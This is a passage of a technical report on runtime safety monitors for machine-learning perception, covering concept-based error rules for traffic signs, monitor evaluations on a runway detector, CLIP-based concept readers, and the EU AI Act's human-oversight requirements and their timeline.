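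They also propose measuring how serious a failure is by counting the wrong concepts in each image (the Hamming distance). The ice sign scores 7. The missed roadwork sign scores 1 because the detector missed only the symbol, and the harmless red border also scores 1. The count can help engineers find badly degraded images, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a failure is.

### Rules that flag impossible signs

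A car can also use the same concepts to detect mistakes on the road, where nobody knows the true values. Costa de Araujo and colleagues propose five rules: a sign must have exactly one main colour, exactly one shape, at most one border colour, at most three numbers and at most three symbols. A reading that breaks a rule must contain a mistake, so the car can ignore the reading or alert the driver.

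They do not report how many errors the rules catch or how often the rules reject a correct label. The four mistaken readings they publish give some idea, though they chose these examples to illustrate different points. The last two columns show the results of applying the five rules and a stricter one, which requires the reading to match one of the 43 lists exactly.

| True sign | Detector's mistake | Output | Breaks one of the five rules | Breaks the stricter rule |
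|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadwork | misses the symbol | yield | no | no |
| End of 80 km/h limit | adds a red border | correct | no | yes |
| Beware of ice or snow | seven concepts wrong | keep right | no | apparently not |
| Priority road | finds no colour, border or shape | no entry | yes | yes |

The five rules catch one of the three wrong labels. The stricter rule catches no more of them and also flags the one correct label. Neither the five rules nor the stricter one flags the missed roadwork sign, the most dangerous error for this system, because a roadwork sign without its symbol has the same list of concepts as a yield sign.

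A better concept list could close that gap. Engineers who design codes for noisy radio links choose code words that differ in several places, so that one error never turns one valid word into another. The developer could do the same here by replacing "triangular" with "triangle pointing up" and "triangle pointing down". The lists for roadwork and yield would then differ in three concepts instead of one. If the detector missed only the symbol, the reading would be a white, red-bordered triangle pointing up with no symbol. No sign on the list matches that, so the stricter rule would raise an alarm. This works only if the detector reads the concepts separately. If it recognises whole signs, then when it mistakes one sign for another it will report the other sign's whole list, and no rule about concepts can catch that.

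The four groups of test images show the limit on how well any alarm based on wrong concepts can perform. A perfect checker who knew every true concept would flag all 285 wrong labels and 57 of the 12,345 right ones, a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. Real rules can only approach this performance, since they detect inconsistencies rather than mistakes.

### Three kinds of monitor in an aircraft

A safety monitor is a component that checks another component during operation. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes its job as detecting when the system has violated a safety property and then triggering a corrective action. The monitor should be simple, so that it is more reliable than the component it checks. For example, a factory robot can avoid people by comparing its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle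 that a laser detects.

A road camera has no such simple check. A laser alone cannot reliably tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for every object would be unusable. Concept readings could provide that distinction, but they come from another neural network, so the monitor may be no more reliable than the system it checks.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how well current monitors work on a camera system that finds the runway during landing. They sort monitors into three kinds:

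- An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the system is working in the conditions it was built for. Theirs compared the aircraft's position and angles with the allowed approach path.
- An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. Theirs measured brightness, saturation, entropy (here, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges, and raised an alarm if any value was extreme.
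- An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs of an error inside the network or in its output. Theirs recorded the ranges of values in one of the network's last layers during correct detections, and raised an alarm when a new detection fell outside them.

The test used 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways that the network had not seen. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images, under a strict standard for how closely the predicted box had to fit the runway. The published figures are shares of all images. The next table converts them into the share of errors caught, the share of correct results rejected, and the share of alarms that were justified.

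| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Alarms that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| OMS | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors and rejected more than a third of the correct results. A random alarm would be justified 20% of the time, so the first two monitors were barely better than chance at finding errors. This is a slightly unfair test of the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the allowed approach even when the network gets them right. The OMS monitor, which uses information from the network itself, was clearly better.

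The ranking changed when Dario and colleagues degraded the images. With the strongest random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The OOD monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. The OMS monitor caught 6% of the errors and rejected 46% of the correct results, so the results it accepted were more likely to be wrong than those it rejected. In light fog, the OOD monitor caught only 37% of the errors and rejected 41% of the correct results. The researchers conclude that such monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

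None of these monitors uses named concepts. In this scheme, a monitor based on a concept layer would be an OMS monitor, because the layer's values come from the network being monitored. The traffic-sign rules would check whether those values are consistent. Noise that damages the network's internal values would probably damage its concept readings too, so a manufacturer would need to measure how well a concept alarm works in fog and noise as well as on clean images.

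Named concepts could also help the ODD monitor. The landing system is meant for clear daylight without fog or rain, but the monitor could not check these conditions because the images came without weather information. A detector for "fog" could supply the missing information, and it would not need to be part of the runway network.

### Reading concepts with a separate model

*Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes such a separate reader, called SemaLens. It uses CLIP, so it needs no labelled concepts and no changes to the system it monitors. CLIP compares each camera frame with captions for the concepts of interest, and a concept counts as present if the similarity is above a threshold (0.4 in the paper's example).

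SemaLens then checks the sequence of readings against a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or eventually happen. In the example, an experimental NASA rover on a marked path must eventually reach a traffic cone. Software converts the rule into a small state machine, which takes the "on path" and "cone" readings for each frame and reports that the rule is satisfied from the third frame onwards.

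The example rule, that the rover eventually reaches the cone, can confirm success but cannot give an early warning of failure. It has no deadline, so a rover that has been stuck for an hour might still reach the cone. To raise an alarm, the rule would need a time limit, such as 60 seconds.

A separate concept reader can warn of a failure even if the decision doesn't depend on its readings. If SemaLens found a construction-site symbol and the car's classifier output "yield", the disagreement would be a good reason to alert the driver. A similar check, comparing planned paths with recognised obstacles, could have triggered an alarm for the driving model that planned paths into obstacles it had recognised.

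The same independence makes the reader's output a poor explanation of what the system did. Suppose a car misses a roadwork sign because its classifier never detected the symbol, but the log shows that SemaLens did. An investigator might wrongly conclude that the classifier also detected the symbol and ignored it. Mavridou and colleagues also describe a module that translates the perception network's internal values into CLIP's, which would bring the reading closer to what the network contains but still would not show what caused the decision.

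*Fighting AI with AI* proposes an idea but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. A hypothetical example shows how good those rates would have to be. Suppose a car passes 100,000 signs, 100 of which are roadwork signs, and its classifier misses 2 of those. The separate reader finds the symbol on 90% of roadwork signs and wrongly reports it on 1% of the others. If the two models' errors are independent, the reader will on average catch 1.8 missed signs and raise 999 false alarms, or about 555 for every missed sign it catches.

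Temporal logic could reduce false alarms by requiring the symbol in three frames in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, this rule would leave only about 0.1 false alarms, and the reader would still catch 1.5 of the 2 missed signs. But consecutive frames show the same sign in the same light, so an error in one frame is likely to recur in the next. The reader and the classifier also use the same image, so mud on the symbol may make both fail. A manufacturer would have to measure how often they fail together.

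*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) warns that extra modules that turn images into named statements can be brittle and poorly calibrated, and may work only in one kind of setting. Its monitor has no separate concept detector. An engineer supplies reference pictures, for example of a robot gripper that is not holding an object, and the monitor measures how far the current picture is from the nearest one in an image model's internal space. In one run, the distance rose from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427 over four frames. The limit was 0.409, so the monitor raised an alert at the last frame, in which the gripper was holding the object.

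This method gives a graded warning, because an operator can see the distance approach the limit. However, the distance is meaningful only relative to the reference pictures. A picture can be far from all of them because the gripper has closed or the lighting has changed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that distance does not always match the distinction an engineer has in mind.

Larger vision-language models might read concepts more accurately, but they need more computing power. *ReAP* (2026) notes that many such monitors for robots have billions of parameters and still have difficulty distinguishing successful from failed actions when the visible difference is small. They may have the same difficulty with a construction-site symbol on a distant sign, which is also a small visual detail.

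### What the AI Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for "appropriate and proportionate" oversight of high-risk systems. Under the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (the Act's term for over-reliance) and interpret the output correctly. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14*, a summary for compliance staff, lists their remaining powers, which are to disregard, override or reverse an output, to intervene, and to stop the system.

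A concept display can help with some of these tasks.

| What overseers must be able to do | What a concept display can add | What else they need |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice anomalies | Missing or contradictory concepts | Each concept's accuracy in rain, dusk and other conditions |
| Stay aware of over-reliance | Nothing by itself | Training, and tests with real users |
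| Interpret the output correctly | The named evidence, if the concepts mediate the decision | Measurements of leakage and any side channel |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A correction that may change the output | A direct override |
| Intervene or stop | Nothing | A control that stops the system safely |

A concept display is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting Article 14. An ordinary network with good documentation, trained overseers and a stop control could meet it, while a CBM without a stop control would probably not. Operators who can edit concepts still need a direct override, because correcting a concept to its true value sometimes leaves a wrong output unchanged or makes it worse. A display that hides a side channel could count against the manufacturer, because it makes overseers more likely to misread the output.

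The part on over-reliance is the hardest to meet. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences of naming this tendency in the law. The Act requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency, not that they resist it, so a manufacturer might satisfy the wording with an on-screen warning. In the sparrow study, people who saw the model's concepts still accepted about half of its wrong labels, and a warning probably would not have changed this much.

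### When Article 14 applies, and to which systems

Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I.

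Annex I has two sections with different effects. Medical-device law is in Section A, so Article 14 would apply directly to a system that grades knee X-rays if the system is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. The Commission can limit the requirement where medical-device law already gives equal protection. The rules will not apply to a model of the device that is on the market by August 2028 unless its design changes significantly.

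Cars fall under Section B, where the list reproduced by Mishcon de Reya includes the EU's regulation on the general safety of motor vehicles as item 19. The amended Act applies only a few of its articles to AI systems in that section, and Article 14 is not one of them. A carmaker that advertised its concept display as compliant with Article 14 would therefore be claiming to meet a rule that does not directly bind it. According to the European Commission's *Article 109* page, the Commission must instead take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts certain detailed rules for vehicles. The same approach applies to civil aviation, so the runway detector would not fall directly under Article 14 either.

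Manufacturers who do fall under Article 14 have little official guidance so far on how to prove compliance. Under the Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard counts as meeting the matching legal requirement. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. The others were still in development after two missed deadlines.
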